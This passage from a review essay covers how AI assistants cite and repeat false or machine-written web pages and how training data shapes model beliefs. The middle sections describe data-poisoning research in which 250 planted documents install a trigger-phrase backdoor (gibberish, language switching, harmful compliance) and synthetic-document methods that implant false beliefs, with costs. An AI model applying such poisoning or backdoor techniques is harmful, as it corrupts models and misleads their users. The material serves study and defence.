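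When the promoting agent stopped halfway through, acceptance among the two small models tested changed by less than a percentage point, because the articles and private notes remained. Claims spread mainly through search results. Qwen3-8B agents accepted 85.0% of claims when they could only search, compared with 27.5% when they could only talk.

Reminding the agents to judge independently lowered acceptance of the false claim only from 84.4% to 79.7%. Adding one article that refuted the claim lowered it to 57.1%, and sending every agent a platform notice that the claim was false lowered it to 27.8%. Yu and colleagues sent only correct notices and included no evidence in them, so the result doesn't show whether agents would drop a true claim just as readily after a false notice.

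## Audits of deployed assistants: what they cite and what they repeat

Auditors put questions to finished products such as ChatGPT and Gemini, then examine the answers and the pages they cite, to find out how often false pages mislead users. Experiments with planted pages show only that false pages can mislead an agent.

### Machine-written sources

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity with 712 questions that people had asked AI tools. The 432 questions on politics and health came from conversations with AI search tools in spring 2025, and the 280 on the environment came from a 2023 log of a climate chatbot. The researchers kept only questions in English and dropped those mainly about countries other than the United States. A program typed each question into the assistants' public websites and collected every page the answers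 cited.

The answers cited 26,266 different pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos could extract the text of 73% of them, and the Pangram detector classed about 16% of those as AI-generated. The true share is probably higher, because the detector missed about 31% of a sample of articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI text. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-generated pages in the audit and wrongly flagged none, about 23% of the pages with extracted text were AI-generated.

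| | Average sources per answer | Share classed as AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 8.4 | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 7.3 | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 7.9 | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 14.7 | 7.3% |

Allaham and Diakopoulos didn't check whether the flagged pages were accurate, and they say that AI-generated text isn't necessarily of low quality. Their 16% is also lower than the figure for the web as a whole, where Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of pages, and a third of English-only ones, contain AI text. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different methods. Ordinary search results for the same 712 questions would have been a better baseline, but the audit didn't collect them.

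The source of the flagged pages matters more. Pangram flagged 44 of the 1,078 pages cited from PubMed Central, an American government archive of biomedical papers, and some of these may well be real experiments that the scientists wrote up with a model's help. By contrast, it flagged all 41 pages cited from Biology Insights and all 28 from Factually, which describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool" and tells visitors that accuracy is hard. Copilot cited Factually more than any other source of AI text when answering questions about politics, so a user who follows one of those citations to check Copilot's answer will find another AI tool's answer.

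An assistant couldn't solve this by banning sites. The 35 sites with the most flagged pages supplied only a quarter of those pages, and they include PubMed Central, Reddit and Wikipedia. Two thirds of the sites with any flagged pages had just one. Labels wouldn't help much either, because Allaham and Diakopoulos checked 200 flagged pages by hand and found none that disclosed the use of AI.

The audit counted pages, many of them on sites written mostly by people. *AI is eating website traffic, websites are blocking AI* (McKay and Spina, 2026) overstates the result by saying that around one in six sources used by AI search tools is an AI-generated website.

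Grokipedia is an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, with articles written by its Grok model. The articles are long and heavily referenced, so they look as if they took far more human work than they did. *The Guardian* reported in January 2026 that ChatGPT had cited Grokipedia nine times in answers to a set of more than a dozen questions. Grokipedia doesn't seem to be a major source overall, since it isn't among the 35 sites on Allaham and Diakopoulos's list, each of which supplied at least 11 flagged pages. An assistant that comes across a Grokipedia article could open its references and cite whichever of them supports the claim.

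### False stories spread by governments

A cited page may have no effect on the answer, so some auditors check whether assistants repeat particular falsehoods. The American broadcaster NPR did this in July 2026 with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions about each story, a neutral one and a leading one that assumed the story was true. One of the leading questions was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had actually shelled.

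NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. An answer counted as a debunk only if it began by correcting the claim, accurately analysed the premise or the sources at some point, and reached the right conclusion. On average, about three quarters of the chatbots' answers met this standard.

NPR also ran the questions through four search engines. A page of results failed only if every relevant link repeated the false story uncritically. This standard favors search engines, because one sound link was enough to pass, whether or not a user would have clicked it. Even so, the chatbots left a false story unchallenged less often than the search engines did.

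The AI summaries above search results did worse than the links below them. Google's summaries debunked most of the false stories, Bing's failed to debunk most, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Microsoft, which owns Bing, said its answers were grounded in search results. That may be part of the explanation, since a summary can be no better than the results it condenses, while a chatbot may search again.

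The best answers traced a claim to its origin. When the researchers asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT said the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. Meta AI, by contrast, attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The story came from a video that imitated the magazine. Only in the sixth paragraph of its answer did Meta AI mention that it could find no official confirmation. Searching the magazine's own site would have been a better check, since anyone can put a magazine's logo on a video.

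These results probably overstate the chatbots' performance somewhat, because NewsGuard had already investigated every story in the test and assistants are likely to do worse on falsehoods that nobody has examined yet. With only 30 questions per chatbot, each score has a margin of error of around 15 percentage points, which is too wide for a reliable ranking. Google, by contrast, objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links.

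### Flooding the web, or filling a gap

Earlier audits were more alarming. In 2024 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false stories from 167 sites that posed as American local newspapers, and the chatbots repeated the stories in a third of responses. John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who had fled to Moscow, had set up the sites. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported a similar rate for claims from the Pravda network, a group of about 150 sites that republish pro-Kremlin material in large quantities. NewsGuard concluded that the network was flooding the web to influence language models, a tactic some researchers call LLM grooming.

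Alyukov and colleagues replied later that year in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* In their small test, chatbots repeated disinformation in 5% of answers and referred to Kremlin-linked sites in 8%, usually with some warning. They attributed these references to data voids, subjects with so little reliable information that a search mostly finds material from interested parties. The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap between 5% and a third, because NewsGuard's audits deliberately include leading questions and requests to write up the false story.

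The results from July 2026 suggest that chatbots mostly don't repeat Kremlin claims about events that reliable outlets have covered thoroughly, and so that the number of pages alone doesn't decide what they repeat. But the number of pages and the scarcity of reliable coverage overlap as explanations. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR of a working paper in which AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce. A propagandist can create both conditions by writing a great deal about something that nobody else has covered.

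According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?*, a website posing as an American think tank published over half a million words and a hundred reports in nine days. *The Guardian* described it as an Israeli-funded effort to get chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments. The Israeli government paid the advertising firm that built the site nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. The amount of text, which would once have suggested a large staff of analysts, is evidence against the site here because 73 of the reports appeared within two days and none had an author's name. An assistant could find that out from the site's own list of publications. The article doesn't report whether any chatbot changed its answers.

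Counting citations can also exaggerate the problem. AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, found that "state-aligned propaganda appeared in 57 percent of responses" to questions about global conflicts. An answer that cites Russian state television to report what Russia claims would count towards that figure. NPR found that assistants mostly cited state-aligned media about as often as search engines linked to them.

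For Claude, though, such sources appeared more often in the answers that failed than in those that succeeded. They may have misled it, or the stories it got wrong may have been the ones with few other sources to cite, as one would expect in a data void.

### Sites that turn assistants away

Reputable publishers can create data voids without meaning to. Many sites now use a file called robots.txt to ask AI companies' crawlers to stay away, because assistants use their articles but send them few readers. McKay and Spina add that sites containing misinformation are far less likely to do this. *Is Misinformation More Open?*, a 2025 study that Allaham and Diakopoulos cite, found that 60% of reputable news sites turned away at least one AI crawler, compared with 9% of misinformation sites.

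Suppose a search would return ten reliable pages and ten unreliable ones if no site blocked the assistant. At these blocking rates, four reliable pages and about nine unreliable ones would remain, so the reliable share would fall from 50% to 31%. The real effect must be smaller, since a site that blocks one crawler may allow others.

AI assistants may lose access to more of the web. Cloudflare, which McKay and Spina say manages at least 30% of the 10,000 biggest sites, announced that from 15 September 2026 it would block AI crawlers by default on pages with advertising. McKay and Spina therefore expect up to 30% of the top sites to disappear from Google's AI summaries. That figure is an upper limit because the default doesn't cover pages without advertising and site owners can change it. The summaries might lose a newspaper's investigation of a company that sells paint stripper, but they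 would keep a health agency's ad-free advice on lead paint.

Blocking doesn't always work, either. In a 2025 test of eight chatbots, Columbia Journalism Review found that some retrieved information from publishers that had blocked their crawlers. The chatbots may have ignored the publishers' requests not to be crawled, or found copies on other sites. If they used copies, blocking the original left them with a version whose origin is harder to establish.

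### Fake shops

Shoppers can lose money if an assistant relies on the wrong page. *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, describes a test by Podqi, a company that protects brands against counterfeiting. Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about 151 brands in two rounds in September 2026 and collected 6,795 answers. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

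Podqi has an interest in making the danger look large, and it defines a risky answer broadly. It counted any answer that named a shop impersonating a brand, a seller of suspected counterfeits, or an abandoned web address that a fraudster might later buy, even if the answer only warned against the site. About 9% of all answers contained a risky site. Of those, 57% recommended it as a place to shop (roughly 5% of all answers), 34% gave it without comment, and 9% advised against it. The test doesn't show how many people followed such links or lost money.

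The wording of the questions mattered. Landymore (2026) quotes several of them in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, including one that asked for a brand's regional websites. Questions about regional sites and international delivery produced risky addresses in 16% of answers. Some brands had no regional shops, and the assistants sometimes invented them. Like NPR's question about the monastery, a question about a nonexistent shop assumes something false, and the assistant gives an answer that fits the assumption.

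In one case, Perplexity called an unrelated site the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and vouched for its goods. The assistant could have checked whether the brand's own website linked to the shop. A fraudster can fill a fake shop with links to the real brand, but would have to break into the brand's site to add a link back.

That check fails when the brand's own site is gone. Android Authority reports that fraudsters built convincing copies of Russell & Bromley's website after it stopped being an independent retailer. The scam-checking service Ask Silver found cloned shops like these in ChatGPT's shopping results. Risky sites were about half as common in answers about well-known brands as in answers about smaller ones, which fits the idea that assistants do worst when they have little other information.

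### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed how little it takes to fill a data void. Germain wrote an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" for a low-traffic personal website. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that the article took 20 minutes to write. The article ranked its author first, described an invented South Dakota championship, and mixed made-up competitors with real journalists who had agreed to appear. Within a day Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, but Claude wasn't.

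The assistants could have noticed that the ranking's author was also its winner. They often overlook this kind of self-interest. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain mentions a study of searches for the best product in a category, in which ChatGPT cited a company's own blog post ranking that company first in about 44% of cases.

The assistants could also have searched for the championship itself. A real one would probably have left a trace elsewhere, such as a results page, a local news story or a competitor's boast. Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten real contests leave such a trace and invented ones never do. Finding nothing then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1, so an assistant that gave the claim even odds after reading the article should lower them to 1 to 10, or about 9%. The assistants could then have answered honestly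 that the claim appears on one journalist's personal website and that nothing else supports it.

Katie Notopoulos of *Business Insider* then tried and failed to take the title with an article about a later contest. Germain suspects that the original hoax had gained support from other blog posts and from the BBC article that repeated the claim to debunk it. If so, the system was counting mentions of the claim regardless of whether they supported it.

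Gizmodo found that ChatGPT had changed its answer and that Google's overview now said there were no prominent technology journalists known for competitive hot-dog eating. But Germain had planted a second article, about traffic police officers who were good at hula-hooping. When the host of the *Scientific American* interview searched for it, Google's overview described an officer who directed Miami's traffic while spinning three hoops. Google had evidently corrected the answer that made the news without fixing the underlying weakness.

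Assistants can repeat false claims even when a better source is available. The marketing-software company Ahrefs invented a brand, gave it an official page of questions and answers, and planted a false "investigation" of it on the blogging site Medium. Ahrefs' *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* reports that Gemini, Grok, Perplexity, Copilot and Google's AI Mode all relied on the Medium article over the official page, repeating the founder's name and the city it supplied. The official page was also an interested source, but the brand was in a position to know who its founder was. One other assistant was never fooled, but only because it never used the brand's website, which would not help a real new business.

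### An invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher in Sweden, invented a disease called bixonimania to see whether AI systems would accept it. According to Smithsonian magazine, the team posted two blog posts and two preprints in early 2024. They left plenty of clues that the disease was fake, including a lead author whose name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser", and a title containing the words "A Real B.S. Design". Chatbots still began to describe the disease as real.

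Osmanovic Thunström thought the blog posts might have some effect, but was surprised by how much weight the preprints seemed to carry. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström calls preprints "academia's sort of tabloids" because anything can end up there. Models may still respond to a preprint's scientific format. Omar, a researcher quoted in *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, says hallucination rates rise when text looks professional and reads as if a doctor wrote it.

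Three researchers at a medical institute in India made the same mistake, citing the preprints in a paper in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus*, which later retracted it. Before the retraction, an assistant looking for confirmation could have found a reviewed paper that mentioned bixonimania. The assistant would have had to follow the paper's references back to the preprints to discover that it added no independent evidence.

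An assistant could have made several other checks from the start. A real disease usually has an entry in medical reference works and a history of case reports by unconnected doctors. Its discoverer has usually published something else and works at a place that can be contacted. The assistant could even have translated the author's name. These checks require no medical knowledge, and most take only a few searches. But nothing would have prompted them if a model had absorbed the preprints in training and answered without searching. Allaham and Diakopoulos found that 12% of answers to health questions cited no sources.

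The hoax also led to a viral thread in May 2026 that falsely claimed ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. The blog aicentral traced the number to OpenAI's estimate of how many health questions ChatGPT receives each day, which is unrelated to the disease.

### Chosen questions, changing products and missing comparisons

An audit's results can depend on which questions the auditor chooses. At a March 2026 event, recorded in FDD's *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026), an auditor described asking questions that ranged from neutral to malicious. The more slanted the question, the more Russian propaganda the assistants cited. Neutral and malicious questions are both worth testing, since some users ask slanted questions, but an average across them depends on how many of each the auditor wrote.

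Answers also vary from one attempt to the next. In an experiment by the marketing agency Fractl, reported by ConsumerAffairs (2026), about half of the brands that AI models recommended changed when researchers repeated the same question. An auditor who asks each question only once therefore can't tell whether a mistake is consistent or occurred by chance.

A product may have changed by the time anyone reads an audit of it. The share of answers that included risky shops fell from 12% to 7% between Podqi's two rounds of testing, both in the same month. After NPR shared some of Bing's failures with Microsoft, those searches stopped producing an AI summary. Such changes make the published rates out of date. They also make the same questions unreliable for later tests, because a company may have fixed only those answers.

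Most audits lack a baseline, which makes their figures hard to interpret. NPR and NewsGuard compared chatbots with search engines, but they asked only about false stories, so, as in *The Facade of Truth*, a model that rejected every story would have scored very well.

Showing that a particular page caused an answer is also hard, because the model may have given the same answer without it and only found the page to cite as support. Germain's hoax is an unusually clear case. Nobody had ever ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat, so the assistants can only have got the answer from that article. But one hoax can't show how often this happens, and measuring that with more hoaxes would mean filling the real web with false pages, which is a good reason for researchers to build imitation webs instead.

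## Training studies: what models absorb and whether they learn who to trust

An assistant that answers without searching relies on what its model absorbed in pretraining. At that stage the model can't look anything up, as a search agent can, and it usually sees a page's text without its address or date. The training procedure tries to reduce

loss = −Σ log P(token | earlier tokens)

This formula does not depend on who wrote the page or whether it is true. Learning to predict an invented lead reading lowers the loss just as learning to predict a real one does.

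During pretraining, pages affect each other only indirectly, by adjusting the same internal numbers. A model may favour a claim just because the claim appeared often, and it can't later check whether the pages had copied one another. Further training can make a model respond less to repetition, as Schuster and colleagues found with repeated tables, but that changes how the model uses text in its prompt, so somebody still has to judge the pages before pretraining.

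### What quality filters reward

Developers mostly leave this judgement to filters. One example is FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection from 2024, which Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Beyond URLs*. The model Llama 3 70B scored 410,000 samples of web text from 0 to 5 for educational value. A small program learned to predict those scores and rated the rest of the text, and the collection kept only text with a rounded score of at least 3. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026), a paper on medical training data, puts the surviving share at about 8% of general web text. A cut-off of 2 would have kept 36%.

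The scoring prompt, which *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reprints with small changes, adds points one at a time. A page earns the first point for some basic information on an educational topic, and a disorganised or incoherent page scores low. A well-organised page of invented figures can score well on these criteria.

DCLM, another collection from 2024, used a simpler program that sorts text into good and bad. The good examples used to train it included questions and answers generated by language models, and the bad ones were ordinary web pages, according to *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025). *GneissWeb* (2025) describes a filter that relied even more on machine-written text. Of its 200,000 good examples, 190,000 were textbooks, blog posts, stories and similar pieces written by a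 Mixtral model. The bad examples were 200,000 web documents that another Mixtral model had scored low. A program trained this way may partly learn to recognise machine-written prose and rate it highly.

*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) provides direct evidence that style affects such filters. Web pages that researchers rewrote in the style of Wikipedia got higher FineWeb-Edu scores in all 26 subject areas. The researchers then asked people to rate pages whose scores had changed most, using the original criteria. People's ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than those of the language model whose scores the filter learned from, so part of the fault lies in those scores. The gap would probably be smaller on a random sample of pages.

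Text that a model wrote for training can score higher than text from an encyclopedia. In *It's All Training* (2026), the FineWeb-Edu program gave average scores of 2.23 to SYNTH (a fully synthetic collection), 1.64 to a collection made from Wikipedia, and 1.21 to general web text. The test covered only 100 documents from each collection. SYNTH's creators designed it to be instructive, so ordinary AI-written web pages may score lower.

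If filters favor pages that contain AI text, filtering will raise those pages' share of the data. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of crawled pages contain AI text. If a filter kept 16% of those pages but only 8% of the others, then from 10,000 pages it would keep 384 with AI text and 608 without, raising the share with AI text from 24% to 39%.

Filters still help. *From Data to Device* (2026) reports that the developers of a German model found that a version trained on rejected text did worst on German tasks. Organisation and coherence distinguish a chemistry lesson from a page of menus and advertisements.

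### What 250 documents can plant

Some of the text that passes a filter may have been planted to change the model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how much planted text an attacker would need. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data.

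Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

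The largest model in the study saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but it was no harder to poison. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needed a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

The result is alarming for security, but the models learned a habit rather than a false belief, and the habit appears only after a particular phrase. Clean pages hardly ever contain that phrase, so they provide no training against the habit, however many there are. By contrast, a model trained on a false claim about the dangers of lead is also trained on thousands of pages that contradict it, and a larger collection will contain more of those pages.

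The comparison is closer when a hoaxer wrote the only texts about a subject, as with the disease bixonimania, because adding clean data doesn't add contradictions. A fixed number of false pages might then be enough to mislead a model at any scale, although Souly and colleagues didn't test this.

They did test two other behaviours, neither of which involved a false statement about the world. In one, a model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German after the trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, but further training on clean text slowly weakened the behaviour. In the other, models learned during fine-tuning to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present.

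### Beliefs taught through synthetic documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted false claims in a model to test whether developers could deliberately edit what it believes, perhaps for safety reasons. Their method closely resembles a synthetic consensus. For each claim, a language model wrote 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web documents and further trained Llama 3.3 70B, which had already been trained as an assistant, on the mixture.

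One of the 24 claims was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The trained model repeated this when asked, and also used it in tasks that didn't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. It usually kept repeating the claims when told that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, and it also did so when a second model argued against them over four turns. In a separate test on a reasoning model, longer reasoning made almost no difference.

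When the model got the same claims through its instructions instead, it used them in its answers but often gave them up when challenged. A user therefore has a better chance of arguing an assistant out of something it has just read than out of something it learned in training.

The probability a model assigned to a claim before training was a good predictor of how firmly it held the claim afterwards. For example, a model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, which contradicts basic physics, did not hold it consistently. It would use the false law to solve a problem, then identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text.

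Slocum and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity to separate true statements from false ones, and these mostly labeled the planted claims as true. A stricter version, trained on a smaller model, could still distinguish most planted falsehoods from real knowledge. It missed the most plausible ones, including every claim about events after the model's original training data ended, which nothing in that data could have contradicted.

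Signs of credibility in the documents hardly mattered. In one test, the researchers rewrote the documents to name well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none, and each version instilled the claim equally well. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened the effect on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. Even obvious flaws, such as leftover "[Name Here]" placeholders, made little difference. Documents instilled the claim better when they stated it directly and agreed with each other.

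This suggests that a model in training may not discount shoddy or anonymous pages. Effort cues may therefore have less effect on what the model learns from a page than on whether the filter includes that page in the training data.

Belief in most claims began to emerge with 2,000 to 10,000 training documents. For the more plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked just as well when the total amount of training stayed the same. For one implausible claim, cutting the set from 40,000 documents to 2,000 lowered belief from 80% to 50%. Training on different documents also helped the model apply a claim in unfamiliar situations much more than training on paraphrases did.

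Generating 40,000 documents cost about $80 with one model and $16 with another. Getting them into the training data is harder for an outsider. In this experiment, they made up half the data in a further round of training, after the model had finished its normal training. They would be a tiny fraction of a pretraining collection, so the figure of 2,000 to 10,000 isn't a threshold for poisoning the web.

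### Learning which source has been useful

A model could avoid some of this if it learned during training to absorb more from sources that had proved reliable. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) found a small effect of this kind in an artificial setting.

One study gave famous people random aliases and fine-tuned Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages. The first stage included questions and answers about the aliases, along with definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", in which "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a tag that stands for a source. Definitions with one tag always matched the answers, while those with a second tag never did. For example, if a definition with the first tag linked xyz to Cleopatra, the answer to a question about what xyz did was "queen". The tags were random strings,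 so the model could learn which one to rely on only from how well its definitions matched the answers.

The second stage contained only new definitions and no questions about them. All were correct, but a third carried the reliable tag, a third the unreliable one, and a third a tag the model hadn't seen before. Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag rather than the unreliable one. The difference was small but statistically clear. It first appeared in models with about a billion parameters and grew with model size, which suggests it could be stronger in today's much larger models.

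Krasheninnikov and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Each training example moves the model's parameters in some direction. After the first stage, a definition with the reliable tag moved them in a direction closer to the one that would help with the matching questions, so learning the definition also improved the answers. The effect weakened when the model processed more examples per update, but its overall performance also got worse.

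The model could also rely on a tag too much. When the researchers made the tags accurate only 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag. Trusting the tag may be reasonable when the model can't check a definition, but here the training data included answers that contradicted the false ones. In the same way, a fraudster could do real damage by buying a site with a long accurate record.

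When asked directly which person an alias stood for, the model did better on definitions with the unfamiliar tag than on those with the reliable tag. This result remains unexplained, and it reversed when the researchers combined the two stages.

The tags also tracked usefulness for predicting other text, which isn't quite the same as truth. A site that repeats a popular conspiracy theory helps a model predict the many other pages that repeat it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that such apparent agreement could poison a model. A synthetic consensus could have the same effect.

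Slocum and colleagues may have found no benefit from famous names because their documents agreed so completely that they left little doubt for a name to reduce. Unlike the tags, the names also weren't correlated with accuracy during the experiment.

### Marking a statement as false

Marking a false page as false may not fully stop a model from learning from it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested a similar idea in a side experiment, replacing the random tags with "is" and "is not" and skipping the first stage. When asked which person an alias stood for, the model was more likely to give the name from an "is" statement than from an "is not" statement. On questions about the person, such as which country they lived in, the "is" statements had no such advantage.

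The marking worked on one kind of test and failed on another. The statements were only a few words long and the model was small by current standards, so a clear warning on a full page might work better. But developers shouldn't assume that putting "this is false" at the top of a page will keep a model from absorbing the claim.

### Teaching a model to name its source

If a model could cite the source of what it learned in training, a user could at least check it. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried to train TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, to do this. They made 100,000 short documents from facts about invented people, gave each document an identifying code, and trained the model on the text and codes together. They then used half of the documents to train it to answer questions and cite the codes,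 and tested it on the other half.

The position of the code mattered a great deal. With one code at the start or end of a document, the model could answer questions but seldom cited the right document, apparently because it had linked the code to the whole document rather than to individual facts. With the code after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of questions correctly, compared with 80.9% when it had trained without codes. Its first choice of citation was right for 47.3% of the questions it answered correctly, so it gave both the right answer and the right source for about 42% of all questions.

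Repeating the codes within each document made the training text about 80% longer and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. A shorter version, which put one code at the end and taught the model to recite the rest of the document before citing it, gave reasonable results. Both versions needed several copies of each document, each with the sentences in a different order.

The test was easier than the real web because each fact appeared in only one document and the software let the model cite only codes that existed. Khalifa and colleagues suggest using the method only for sources already known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia. The developer still has to choose those sources, because a code identifies where a fact came from but not whether to believe it.

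### Putting the web address before the text

Showing the model each page's address is much simpler. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called MeCo. For the first 90% of training, every document starts with the name of its site, such as en.wikipedia.org, and the model has to predict only the text that follows. For the last 10%, the names disappear so that the model learns to work without them.

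The researchers tried this on models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters, and it helped at every size. A model with 1.6 billion parameters did as well as one trained normally on 50% more text. To find out why, they put other things in front of the text.

| Placed before each document | Average score on ten tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.7 |
| Only the ending, such as "org" | 56.2 |
| Name of the site | 56.7 |
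| Random code for each site | 56.7 |
| Topic chosen by a language model | 56.6 |

A random code worked as well as a site's real name, so the benefit came from learning which documents belonged together, by site or by topic, and not from anything the model knew about a site's reputation. Gao and colleagues think the model may learn by itself to take more from useful groups of documents, or just better organise what it reads.

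One of the ten tests, TruthfulQA, measures whether models repeat common misconceptions. The score rose from 35.2 to 38.5 with site names, but training on more text alone raised it to 37.8. This gives little reason to think that the model learned whom to believe from the names.

The model did learn from the names what sort of text to expect from a site. When the researchers put a trivia site's address before common-sense questions, it got 60.9% right, compared with 53.6% with the address of the forum 4chan. Made-up addresses, such as factquizmaster.com, also helped. A fabricator could presumably benefit from this by choosing a site name that sounds factual.

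Fan and colleagues tested more kinds of label on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With full web addresses, the model performed as well after 60 billion tokens as it did after 100 billion tokens of normal training. An exact FineWeb-Edu score worked about as well, but a rounded score didn't help, and combining the exact score with the address gave no lasting benefit over using one alone. The exact score is an estimate of how educational a page looks, so this label brings the filter's preference for style into training.

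At least one large model has since used the technique. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model that received the type, language, subject area and source of each text during pretraining. Like Gao and Fan, its developers wanted to make training more efficient. Higher general test scores can't show whether a model gives a new claim more weight when it comes from a health agency than when it comes from an anonymous blog. Testing that would take an experiment like Krasheninnikov's with real sites and realistic pages.

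Models do pick up reputations in another way, by reading what people write about sources. The models that Ahdritz and Kleiman tested could identify an encyclopedia as more reliable than fan fiction. But a model may have learned that from one set of pages and absorbed the fan fiction itself from another.

### Model collapse

Models may also get worse as they train on each other's output, a problem researchers call model collapse. A model tends to reproduce common material more faithfully than rare material, and chance alone can make rare material disappear. Suppose one text in a hundred mentions an unusual way to remove paint, and a model that has learned this proportion exactly writes 100 new texts. The chance that none of them mentions the method is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If none does, and the next model trains only on those texts, it can't learn the method.

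The outcome depends on whether synthetic text replaces human text or is added to it. If the developer keeps the original hundred texts and adds the new ones, a model can still learn the method from the originals, however many generations follow. Real developers are closer to this case, because web archives still hold pages from before 2022, when almost none contained AI text. Developers would have to discard those pages to replace human text entirely.

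Dolezal and colleagues estimate that 35% of new sites contain AI text, and argue that this makes model collapse a practical concern. They point out that researchers don't yet know whether collapse happens only when a model learns from its own output, or also when it learns from web text written by many different models. Newer human knowledge is most at risk, because the old archives don't contain it. Still, developers now choose to train on synthetic text, which isn't harmful in itself, and *It's All Training* describes a method that uses only synthetic text.

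### What a developer can do with a doubtful page

Developers can exclude doubtful pages, give them less weight, label them, or verify them before use.

Exclusion is the simplest choice but needs a good test of what to exclude. A detector of machine-written text would remove the chemist's machine-worded experiments along with the invented ones, and keep false pages that people wrote. Using only well-connected sites would discard much of the crawl. Visokay and colleagues report that the least-connected 99% of sites hold 70.5% of its pages, and include a Swedish rabbit breeder, a German hair salon and a Louisville dog-walking service. Exclusion makes more sense for pages with specific evidence against them, such as those belonging to a known network of fake newspapers.

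Giving pages less weight makes sense when they seem to share an origin. If one company published 500 pages making the same claim, a developer could include only a few of them, or sample the whole group as often as a single page. This would limit the effect of repetition without anyone having to decide whether the claim is true. Finding the group is difficult because a program that looks for matching text will miss reworded copies. Shared ownership, links and publication dates may be better evidence of a common origin than the wording.

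Labelling a page with its site's name takes little extra computing because the crawler already has the name. The label should come from the crawler's record, not from the page. Labels may make a model more efficient and easier to steer, but the evidence so far doesn't justify including a dubious page on the assumption that the model will give it less weight because of its label.

Verification is the only one of the four that deals with accuracy directly, and it takes the most computing. Gao and colleagues needed about 1,500 hours of processor time just to have a model assign topics to their documents, roughly as much as training the 1.6-billion-parameter model took. Checking facts would take far longer, so developers would have to choose which subjects to check. Subjects with few pages are a sensible place to start, because there may be no other pages to contradict a handful of false ones.

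Nobody will be able to verify some claims, such as the lead readings from one family's house. Developers could leave such claims out of training and let assistants look up the page when someone asks. The assistant could then at least tell the user where the readings came from, which a model that learned them in pretraining usually couldn't.

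## What expert source checking offers, and attempts to give it to models

An assistant that looks up a page still has to decide whether to believe it. Long before language models, fact-checkers, historians, intelligence officers and researchers who study lying had methods for deciding this, and none of these methods gives much weight to how much work a text seems to have taken.

### Lateral reading

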